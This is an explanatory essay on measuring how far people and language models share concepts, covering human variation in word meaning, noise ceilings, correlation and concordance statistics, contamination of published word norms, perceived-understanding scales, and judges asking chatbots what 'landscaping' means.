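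A sample of 100 people will miss some rare groups. To allow for this, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. If many groups have only one member, the sample has probably missed others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

total groups = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people form ten groups, including four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. The researchers used a refined version that also takes account of groups of three and four.

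The first experiment, with about 100 people per word, found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The estimated number of groups in the wider population ranged from about 5 to 50. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians, depending on the word. A second experiment asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features and found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed over whether seals are graceful.

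Many of the groups that Marti and colleagues call different concepts look more like different conceptions of one concept. An admirer and a critic of Barack Obama may compare him to different presidents, yet both use his name for the same man. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a seal or an eagle and still agree on which birds are penguins. The experiments give good evidence that people think about the same things in measurably different ways, but much weaker evidence that they would apply the words to different things.

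Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. These figures are puzzling because if a share p of people choose the penguin, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The 50% is therefore probably not a simple percentage of matching answers, and comparing it directly with the 88% would be a mistake.

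The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or as high as 80%, and guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone gave. Most people whose answer almost nobody shared still thought they were in the majority. A developer who writes an answer key for "vehicle" from her own sense of the word could easily make the same mistake. She would have to collect other people's answers to discover the mistake, because asking them whether the word is clear would invite the same overconfidence.

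### What people's definitions reveal

Durstewitz and Denis Buehler studied variation in people's own descriptions. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts, including plant, rose, jacket and chess, in 100 to 150 characters each. A program turned each definition into a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers designed to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers compared two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and defined

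dissimilarity = (1 − cosine)/2

Sharedness is 1 minus the average dissimilarity between two people's definitions of a concept. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Definitions of different things would also score fairly high. Two people's definitions of a rose had an average cosine similarity of 0.692, which gives a sharedness of 0.846. A definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket had an average cosine similarity of 0.330, which would give 0.665. Sharedness is therefore useful for ranking concepts, but a score of 0.846 doesn't mean that people share 85% of their understanding of roses.

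The second measure, idiosyncrasy, is about whether some people's definitions are consistently far from everyone else's. For each pair of people i and j, the researchers assumed that

dissimilarity = average + aᵢ + aⱼ + remainder

where aᵢ is high if person i's definition is unusual. Idiosyncrasy is the share of the variation between pairs that these personal terms explain:

idiosyncrasy = 2τ²/(2τ² + σ²)

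Here τ² is the variance of the personal terms and σ² is the variance of the remainder. The scores ranged from 0.646 for "game" to 0.725 for "jacket", so roughly two thirds of the variation depended on who was in the pair. Durstewitz and Buehler think this supports the view that people have stable personal understandings of concepts. However, each person defined each concept only once, so an odd choice of words that day would have affected the scores in the same way as an odd understanding.

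Neither measure would reveal the two camps of residents who disagree about the scooter. If the town splits into equal halves, and each resident is close to their own half and far from the other, each resident's average distance from the others is the same. Idiosyncrasy would be close to zero despite the deep disagreement. To find the camps, a measurer needs to look for groups, as Marti and colleagues did.

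### From definitions to judgments about cases

Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether a person's definitions predict how that person judges examples. Participants read 18 pairs of descriptions, two for each concept, and chose the one in each pair that better matched their understanding of the concept. For "plant", one choice was between an oak in a wild forest and a potted orchid indoors. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of their own definition.

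This prediction was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for guessing. The researchers used 89.3% as a ceiling, because that is how often people gave the same answer when a question was repeated. The definitions achieved about a third of the possible improvement over guessing. Most of this improvement didn't depend on whose definition was used, since predictions from another participant's definition were right 60.6% of the time. Based on the counts in the paper, always predicting the more popular answer would have been more accurate than using either definition, at about 72%, although this requires knowing which answer is more popular.

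On this measure, even people's definitions only partly predict how they apply words. The embedding program probably caused some of the errors. When the choice for "clothing" was between a T-shirt and a pair of shoes, 114 of 115 people chose the T-shirt. The main program predicted 64% of these choices correctly, while two alternative programs predicted about 94%. The task is also an imperfect test of application because people choose the more typical example. Someone who chooses an oak over an orchid as the more typical plant would presumably still call the orchid a plant.

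Other researchers have also struggled to connect people's definitions with their judgments about examples. Durstewitz and Buehler quote the psychologist James Hampton calling one such failure "a disturbing null result". Some language models define concepts well but apply them badly. Before treating such a gap as peculiar to models, researchers should give people the same task and measure their gap too.

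### Whether models are as varied as people

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, which would require the models to reproduce human disagreement as well as the average answer. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this with ten 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families. They grouped the models into five pairs, in which one model had extra "alignment" training, which uses the preferences of people or of another AI system to shape a model's answers.

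The researchers simulated populations by increasing the randomness of the models' output or telling them to answer as people of various ages, places and occupations. They then asked the models the similarity questions that Marti and colleagues had used, and which colour they associated with each of 199 words. No model matched human diversity in the colour task, and only a few models without the extra training did so in the similarity task. Aligned models were generally less diverse than their unaligned counterparts, though some Gemma results were exceptions.

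The simulated participants disagreed with one another at least as often as people do. But their disagreements rarely divided them into distinct groups, which suggests that the disagreements were mostly noise. Someone who measured only the amount of disagreement would have missed this difference.

Murthy and colleagues tested small models that are now old, so their results may not hold for current systems. There is evidence of low diversity in some later models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training. Durstewitz asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 sensitive concepts, such as gender and addiction. He repeated each question 20 times and compared the answers with a large survey of human word associations. For 22 of the concepts, the model's answers were closer to the average person's than people's answers were to one another's,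 but human answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's.

These two results are compatible, because an answer in the middle is fairly close to everyone's. If three people rate the scooter 1, 4 and 7, they differ from one another by an average of 4 points. A model that always answers 4 differs from them by an average of only 2. A model can therefore agree with people better than they agree with one another by giving middle answers that leave out their differences.

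As part of a study of 23 models in 13 languages, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from different models with answers from different people. This is a fairer comparison than asking one model the same question 20 times and comparing its answers with those of 20 people. Most pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of people did, so using several models instead of one may not produce answers as varied as people's.

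### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of the average person would not score perfectly against a sample of people, because a different sample would have given slightly different averages. To calculate this limit, the noise ceiling, for average ratings, researchers usually split the raters into two random halves, average the ratings in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation is r, then

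reliability of the full average = 2r/(1 + r)

noise ceiling = √(2r/(1 + r))

The first formula, the Spearman–Brown correction, accounts for the full group giving a steadier average than half of it. Reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that comes from real differences between the items rather than chance differences between samples. Its square root is the correlation that a model with the true values would reach. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for brain recordings, and *SCRIBE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human ratings.

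Suppose a model's typicality ratings for a set of vehicles correlate 0.60 with the human averages. What this means depends on how well the two halves of the raters agree:

| | Halves correlate 0.65 | Halves correlate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the full average | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Model's correlation as a share of the ceiling | 68% | 61% |
| Share of the explainable variation that the model captures | 46% | 37% |

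The last row divides the square of the model's correlation by the reliability. The model does somewhat better relative to what is possible when the human data are noisier, but it falls well short in both cases. Maier and colleagues note that researchers often mistake the correlation between the halves for the highest possible correlation. The model would then appear to reach 92% of the ceiling in one case and 63% in the other, and someone might wrongly conclude from the 92% that it was almost perfect.

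A model's predictions can correlate more strongly with one half of a human sample than the other half does, because the predictions don't have the sampling noise that each half has. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one model's predictions of ideological differences in survey answers correlated 0.47 with half of the human sample, while the other half correlated 0.35 with it.

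Sometimes models differ from people by more than noise can explain. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for abstract nouns and sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and sensory experience. They then compared how often each category came up for each word with how often it came up in people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97.

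However, a ceiling close to 1 doesn't mean individuals agree. Averages become more reliable as the number of raters grows, even if the raters disagree as much as before. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a single person's rating of how safe a street looks has a reliability of only 0.138. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 100 such ratings would have a reliability of 0.94. Similarly, random halves of the town would each contain about as many residents who rate the scooter 7 as who rate it 1. Both halves would average about 4, so comparing their averages would hide the disagreement.

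A measurer therefore has to decide whether the model should match the average or resemble an individual. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates separate ceilings for the two. The distinction also matters for yes-or-no answers. If 70% of residents call the scooter a vehicle, a model that says yes agrees with a random resident 70% of the time, while two random residents agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model scores higher than residents do on average, but its answer cannot represent the 30% who say no.

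### What to report about the human sample

Researchers should report the average human answer to each item, the spread of answers, the number of people who answered, and how consistent they were when asked again. They should also look for groups who answer differently. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends treating variation between people as something to explain, and asking whether models reproduce its structure. If a model matches only the average human answers, the result supports only a claim about averages.

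The participants in these studies are unrepresentative of people in general. Marti and colleagues recruited Americans online, while 60% of the participants who wrote definitions for Durstewitz and Buehler were students and 81% were not native English speakers. In his analysis of word associations, Durstewitz found that differences in age correlated with differences in how people understood 10 of 25 social and economic concepts, including education and ethnicity. The correlations were about 0.2 at most, so age explains little of the variation, but a sample of students would still miss some of it.

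To check whether a group differs from the rest, a measurer can compare how far its members are from the general population with how far people in that population are from one another. For the mobility scooter, she might report that 58 of 100 adults in the town called it a vehicle, but only 2 of the 12 scooter users among them did. A model that classifies the scooter as a vehicle would match the majority's answer but not that of most scooter users, the people the ban would keep out.

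## Collecting and comparing ratings

Before comparing a town's ratings of vehicles with a model's, a researcher has to make sure that both answered the same question. Psychologists developed ways to do this for people long before language models existed. They publish average human ratings for thousands of words, called norms, and researchers who test models mostly reuse these norms and the instructions given to the human raters.

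### Choosing what to ask

Two sets of norms come up often. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people, aged about 22 on average, rated 5,553 English words on nine scales, including how pleasant, exciting and concrete they are. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words by how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) recommends testing models on as many norms as possible, because each covers a different aspect of meaning. However, some scales have little to do with meaning. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) dropped the Glasgow scales for how familiar a word is and for the age at which people learned it, which is not a sensible question to ask a model.

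These are all property ratings, where a participant scores one thing at a time on a named property. Alternatively, the measurer can show participants two things and ask how similar they are. Property ratings show what a disagreement is about. If the model gives the mobility scooter a higher score for speed than the residents do, the measurer knows to look into speed. But she can only find disagreements about properties she thought to include. If the residents care most about whether a device replaces walking, and she has no scale for that, she will miss it. Similarity scores avoid this problem because each participant decides which features count, but the scores don't show which features each participant used.

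Similarity scores also take far more work than property ratings, because n words form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) used 67 everyday words, which make 2,211 pairs. They had complete data from only eight people, who each did three sessions. Doubling the list to 134 words would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, to 8,911. For the 4,442 words that Xu and colleagues compared on every scale, one person would have to score almost ten million pairs, but would give only about 80,000 ratings to cover the same words on 18 property scales.

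### Putting the same question to people and models

The model should get the same instructions as people, word for word if possible. Xu and colleagues had to change theirs because ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body when they asked how far it experienced things through smell or through movements of the torso. They replaced "to what extent do you experience" with "to what extent do human beings experience", and made the same change to the Glasgow questions. As a result, people reported their own experience while the models estimated other people's. Giving some human participants the new wording would have shown whether it affects the answers.

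The direction of the scale also needs checking. In one widely used set of norms, which covers 13,915 words, people rated excitement from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, but the published scores are reversed, so higher numbers mean more excitement. *Machine individuality* (2026) gives models the original wording and then subtracts each answer from 10 to match the published scores. Without this step, words that models rated as calm would be recorded as exciting, and vice versa.

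Measurers should repeat each question in several wordings and orders, because a model's answers can change with either. Xu and colleagues shuffled the words and the scales and ran each model four times. Ogg and colleagues asked their models about each pair in both orders, such as "cow" then "goat" and "goat" then "cow". To vary the wording, measurers might ask both "How typical a vehicle is this?" and "How good an example of a vehicle is this?" They should report the results for each version as well as the average, so that readers can see how much the ratings change with wording and order.

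### One rater or many

A researcher who puts the same question to one model twenty times might count the answers as coming from twenty raters or from one. Ogg and colleagues tried to get many raters out of one model by giving each run a name, such as "Ms. Olson", combining eight surnames with three titles to make 24 simulated participants. The names did not bring GPT-4o's average ratings closer to people's. The correlation was 0.740 with the names and 0.758 without them. The simulated participants also agreed with one another much more than the eight people did. GPT-3.5 came closer to the human level of disagreement, but its average ratings matched people's less well.

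It is safer to treat one model's repeated answers as repeated measurements of one rater. They show how consistent the model is, and averaging them removes some noise. A statistical test that counts twenty answers from one model as twenty participants will overstate the evidence. Using different models adds raters, but their answers tend to be more alike than people's.

Some services report how probable each answer was, which makes many of the repetitions unnecessary. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo rate the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery". Its three likeliest answers were 2, 3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.768, 0.195 and 0.037, so the overall rating was

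2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

This number has decimals, like a human average, but the spread behind it comes from one model's uncertainty and doesn't measure how much people disagree.

### Correlation and the gap it ignores

Most studies compare the two sets of ratings by correlation. If xᵢ is the average human rating of item i, yᵢ is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all items, the Pearson correlation is

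r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The Spearman correlation uses the same formula after replacing each rating with its rank, so it depends only on the order of the items. Suppose that residents and a model rate how good an example of a vehicle each of five devices is, from 1 to 7:

| | Pram | Wheelchair | Mobility scooter | Moped | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
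| Model score | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Gap | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The residents' ratings average 4 and differ from that average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The model's ratings average 5 and differ from that average by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these differences device by device and adding the results gives 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 5. The squared differences add up to 10 for the residents and 2.5 for the model, and √(10 × 2.5) = 5. The correlation is therefore perfect, at 5/5 = 1, even though the model's ratings are too high by an average of (2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 1 point.

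Correlation ignores the gap because the formula removes each party's average and spread. Each of the model's scores here is 3 plus half the human score, and any such straight-line relationship that slopes upward gives a correlation of 1. A measurer who wants one number that does take account of the gap can use the concordance coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989:

concordance = 2sₓᵧ / [sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

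Here sₓᵧ is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, and sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances. If we divide by five to get the variances, the result for the five devices is 2 × 1/(2 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.57.

Comparing the order of the ratings is enough when they are used only to rank things, such as when a psychologist needs fifty concrete words and fifty abstract ones for an experiment. It is also safer when two parties may use the scale differently. A cautious rater who never gives more than 5 may still understand "vehicle" the same way other raters do.

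The level of the ratings matters when someone uses a cut-off to make a decision. Suppose the park bans anything rated 4 or higher. It would ban the scooter, the moped and the car if it used the residents' ratings, but all five devices, including the pram, if it used the model's.

Researchers who know how the two scales are related can correct for a difference in level. Doubling the model's scores and subtracting 6 gives the human means exactly, but researchers need human ratings to find that formula. Rescaling doesn't help if the model also puts the items in the wrong order. According to *To Words and Beyond* (2026), language models' estimates of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data at all. Further training on a few hundred human examples generally brought the models' estimates into line with people's.

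### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis starts with each party's table of distances between the items. Similarity scores provide one directly once the measurer reverses them, so that very similar things are a short distance apart. With property ratings, each word becomes a list of scores, and the distance between words i and j is

dᵢⱼ = √[Σₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²]

where xᵢₖ is the score of word i on property k. Xu and colleagues first rescaled every property to have the same average and spread, since otherwise a 9-point scale would count for more than a 5-point one. Other researchers use 1 minus the correlation between two lists as the distance, as *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) does to compare models with brain scans.

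The second step is to correlate the two parties' distances, usually by rank. Suppose the residents and the model gave these distances between four devices:

| Pair | Residents | Model | Residents' rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair and scooter | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Moped and car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scooter and moped | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Wheelchair and moped | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scooter and car | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
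| Wheelchair and car | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for m pairs is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [m(m² − 1)]

The squared differences add up to 9 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 18, so the result is 1 − 108/210, or 0.49. The rows are more informative than the total because they show that most of the disagreement is about the scooter, which the residents place next to the wheelchair and the model next to the moped.

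This method also doesn't detect differences in level. In the earlier example with five devices, the distances between the model's scores are all half the distances between the human means, so the correlation would again be 1. The pairs also aren't independent evidence. Among 67 words, an unusual idea of cows can affect 66 pairs. To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the words in one table many times and count how often the shuffled table matches the other table at least as well as the original did.

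Ogg and colleagues correlated models' ratings with the average of their eight raters and got 0.740 for GPT-4o, 0.696 for GPT-4 and 0.456 for GPT-3.5. They also tested GloVe, a table of word vectors that Stanford researchers computed in 2014 from how often words occur near one another. Its distances correlated with people's at 0.643, so a model's score of 0.64 may reflect only which words occur together. GPT-4o also matched people more closely on pairs from the same category, such as "cow" and "goat" (0.781), than on pairs from different ones, such as "cow" and "phone" (0.598). The better models tended to rate the mixed pairs near zero, while people saw some connections.

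GPT-4o's correlation of 0.740 is higher than the correlation between any two of the eight people, which ranged from 0.363 to 0.654. But it is well below the noise ceiling for their average, which is roughly 0.94 based on those pairwise correlations.

### The split between bodily and other features

Xu and colleagues used both correlation and tables of distances to study how much a system can learn about concepts without a body. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were also trained on images. The models rated words on 18 scales. Seven came from the Glasgow Norms and were not about particular senses or movements: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is), dominance (how much control the word makes someone feel), size, gender, concreteness and imageability. The other eleven, six sensory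 and five motor, came from the Lancaster Norms. For these, the researchers used the 4,442 words in both sets of norms. For the Glasgow scales, they used all 5,553 Glasgow words and got very similar results when they kept only the shared words.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for valence, 0.93 for concreteness and 0.91 for imageability, but at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, which are both sensorimotor scales. To test whether this difference was general, the researchers compared each of the seven non-sensorimotor scales with each of the eleven sensorimotor ones, for 77 comparisons per model. The non-sensorimotor scale had the higher correlation in 65 comparisons for GPT-4, 67 for GPT-3.5, 76 for PaLM 2 and all 77 for Gemini. Among the exceptions, GPT-4 matched people better on touch than on arousal (0.64) or dominance (0.63).

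The researchers also considered individuals. They correlated one run of a model with one person, and asked whether the two were less alike than two people typically are. They did this for every combination of four models and 18 scales:

| Type of scale | Combinations tested | No evidence that the model was less alike | GPT-4's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 scales |
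| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 scales |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 scales |

Failing to find a shortfall does not prove that there is none, particularly on the sensory scales, where the human benchmark was only 105 pairs of people, compared with 22,730 for the Glasgow scales. But small samples make shortfalls harder to detect, so they cannot explain why the researchers detected more shortfalls on the sensory and motor scales.

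The tables of distances gave a more mixed result. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.2 lower again on the motor scales. For the two Google models, agreement was more than 0.2 lower on both the sensory and motor scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, with no clear difference between the two. Xu and colleagues' main conclusion, that agreement declines from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features, therefore fits OpenAI's models better than Google's.

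Learning from images may have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely linked with sight in people's own ratings. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement, and for about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differed in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so images may not be the reason. All four models date from 2023. Xu and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4.

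A model that gives odd ratings for the smell of flowers may still identify flowers correctly. Someone born without a sense of smell would also give unusual ratings on that scale, but could easily recognize a rose. The split that Xu and colleagues found, like the differences that Marti and colleagues found between people, is better evidence of different conceptions than of different extensions.

### Emotion words, metaphors and concreteness

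In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Solar 10.7B rate words and pictures. GPT-4o's ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. For words, the correlation was 0.90 for valence but only 0.79 for arousal. Ratings also varied less across each model's twenty runs than across the human raters.

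Arousal was also a weak point for GPT-4, whose ratings correlated with the Glasgow Norms at 0.64, but a comparison between two groups of people suggests that this may not be a failure of the model. Xu and colleagues compared the Glasgow Norms with an older set of human ratings, collected with a differently worded scale, and found a correlation of only 0.62 on arousal, against 0.93 on valence. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the Glasgow raters on arousal about as closely as another group of people did.

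Mangiaterra and colleagues compared human ratings of 687 Italian and English metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", with ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The metaphors were rated for familiarity, imageability and comprehensibility. The correlations were moderate to strong, and larger models generally did better. Agreement on familiarity was weaker for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or movement, which fits the split found for single words. The models' ratings were also about as good as the human ones at predicting how fast people responded to a metaphor and how strongly their brains reacted.

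GPT-4's result for concreteness was 0.93, well above Gemini's 0.75 and GPT-3.5's 0.71. But the norms may be too simple. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) points out that they give each word a single score, while many words are concrete in some uses and abstract in others. "Shark" names an animal, but in "Lawyers are sharks" it describes a person's character. A model could match the published score for "shark" exactly and still misread that sentence. Researchers interested in figurative uses should therefore collect ratings of words in sentences.

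Model ratings often agree so closely with human ratings that some psychologists now use models to rate words that no people have rated. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) advises against using these ratings unless someone has checked the procedure against human ratings. If a study of shared meaning uses them in place of human ratings, a high score shows only that two models agree.

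### Whether the models had already seen the ratings

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are freely available online, so a model may have been trained on them. Learning about flowers from what people write about them is legitimate, and children do it too. But a model that has memorized the published score for "flower" could repeat it without having anything like a human conception of flowers. Its agreement with people on rated words would then be weak evidence that it would agree with them on words nobody has rated.

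Models do memorize similar material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and reports that models accurately recalled the items, could score them and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. The study did not cover word norms, so it does not show that models remember scores for thousands of words.

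Some evidence suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation. Both sets of norms were public when Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, and there is no obvious reason why copying alone would have produced much better results on concreteness than on hand movements. Xu and colleagues also got mostly similar results with other norms, but those were public too, so this check does not rule out copying. Mangiaterra and colleagues recorded which of their human ratings were online before the models' training data ended. The comprehensibility ratings were not online by then, yet they produced the strongest correlations. This is encouraging, but the set had only 48 metaphors, and it also included literal and nonsensical sentences that are easy to tell apart.

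If a developer has published a model's training data, researchers can search it for the norms. They can also use norms published after the model's stated cut-off date, but outsiders usually cannot verify that date. The most convincing test is to collect new judgments of new words. Suppose a researcher takes 200 words from the Glasgow Norms and 200 that no published norms cover, and has one new group of people rate all 400. If the model's ratings correlate with theirs at 0.90 on the old words and 0.88 on the new ones, memorization explains little of the agreement. If the correlation falls to 0.60 on the new words, memorization is a serious possibility. She would have to match the two lists for word frequency, because models have less ordinary text to learn from when a word is rare, and this could also lower the correlation. She should also check that people agree with each other equally well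 on both lists.

The new ratings of the old words provide a second way to check whether a model was trained on the published ratings. The published averages contain some chance error from the particular people sampled, and a model that was not trained on them cannot reproduce that error. If a model matches the published averages clearly better than it matches equally reliable new averages from similar people, it was probably trained on the published ones.

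Invented words avoid the problem of rarity. The measurer could tell the AI system and the human raters that a "dorvik" is a motorized cart that carries shopping upstairs, then ask how large and noisy it is and how typical it is of a vehicle. Neither could have seen the answers before. She could also keep familiar words and ask a question for which no norms exist, such as how awkward each thing would be to carry onto a bus.

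### Ratings of feeling understood

Some researchers ask people to rate how well an AI understood them in a conversation. Participants again pick a number on a scale, but the model gives no rating to compare with theirs.

Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, investigated what people have in mind when they feel they and an AI understand something alike. They asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in up to three turns from a real conversation, randomly assigning each person to choose a successful or an unsuccessful one. The users then described how they and the AI had seemed to understand the situation similarly and how they had seemed to understand it differently. Liang sorted the answers into themes, Banks challenged the sorting, and they settled on eight themes.

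Five themes came up in answers to both questions: fluency (whether the AI understood the user's words and intentions), aligned operation (whether they shared goals and methods), fluidity (how smoothly the conversation ran), satisfaction with the outcome, and awareness of context. Three more came up only when people described differences: the AI's lack of human-like abilities, its technical limits, and the user's suspicion of its answers.

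The researchers turned this work into a self-report scale. A separate article by Liang and Banks, *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how it was developed and validated. Starting from users' own accounts helps ensure that a scale covers what users care about, but these users were a convenience sample with an average age of 26, most of them students, and all of them described the same AI. To validate a scale like this, researchers typically check that answers to related questions rise and fall together, and that the scores relate as expected to other measures. Passing these checks would show that the scale measures the feeling of being understood, but not that the AI had understood anyone.

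Liang and Banks make this distinction, and argue that the feeling probably matters more socially than whether the AI really understands. They may be right about a chatbot that someone talks to for company, but at the park gate the feeling could be badly misleading. Suppose a woman on a mobility scooter asks the town's chatbot whether the ban on vehicles will affect her visit. It restates her question accurately, remembers that she is bringing her grandchildren, and assures her that anyone without a vehicle is welcome. She gives it the highest rating. When she arrives, the same model classifies her scooter as a vehicle and keeps the gate closed.

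A user may also give a low rating to a model that uses "vehicle" exactly as she does, because it told her something she didn't want to hear and people judge understanding partly by how satisfied they are with the outcome. The feeling of being understood is unreliable even between people, who tend to overestimate how many others share their answers. To test whether ratings track shared meaning, a researcher could have many users rate their conversations with a model, then have each user and the model separately sort the same twenty devices into vehicles and non-vehicles. If users who agree with the model on more devices don't give higher ratings, the ratings can't be used to tell whether a user and the model mean the same thing by "vehicle".

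## Where ratings mislead

A model's ratings are good evidence about its concepts only if they don't depend heavily on how the measurer obtained them. Suppose a model calls the mobility scooter a vehicle when asked one question, but denies it when asked another that means the same. A measurer could then report that the model agrees with the residents or that it disagrees, depending on which question she asked. American courts have run into this problem because some judges now ask chatbots what ordinary words mean.

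### Asking chatbots what "landscaping" means

American judges often read a contract or statute according to its "ordinary meaning", which is what an ordinary English speaker would take it to mean. They usually work this out from dictionaries, hypothetical examples and their own sense of the language. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, also consulted language models. One case was about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline, and Newsom asked, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" The other was about whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them.

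Newsom's main reason was that models learn from a wide variety of text, from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads". He thought this variety would let them predict how ordinary people use words. He was more cautious in the second case, where he recommended models as a supplement to dictionaries.

Asking a model directly what a word means may not draw on its knowledge of how people use the word. Purushothama and colleagues think it likely that the model's answer reflects what people say about language, for instance in dictionaries and online forums, more than how they use it. If so, a model could define "landscaping" very well and still be unreliable when judging whether a trampoline counts as landscaping.

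The researchers therefore asked for verdicts. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies, which more than 1,300 American native speakers had judged in an earlier study, about thirty per scenario. In one, a policy covers car "accessories" and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS. Fifteen models, from the old and small GPT-2 to GPT-4, had to say whether the insurance covered each loss, given how ordinary speakers would understand the key word. Answering yes or no about a case is closer to applying a word than to rating it, so wording can cause problems for either method when the measurer describes the case in words.

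Each model answered every question in nine formats. All nine produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Part of the reason is that some models strongly favoured one answer. Six of the fifteen gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios when the question was a plain yes or no. The table lists the nine formats and the verdicts that would come from a program that always answered "yes" or "A":

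| Format | Verdict of a program that always answers "yes" or "A" |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |
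| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | Covered |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | Not covered |

Such a program would split five to four on every scenario, whatever happened to John. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model (one further trained to follow instructions) came close to this. It answered "covered" to the plain question every time, and its nine verdicts split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. On the plain question alone, it agreed with most people in 84 scenarios (61%), but only because most people favoured coverage in those 84.

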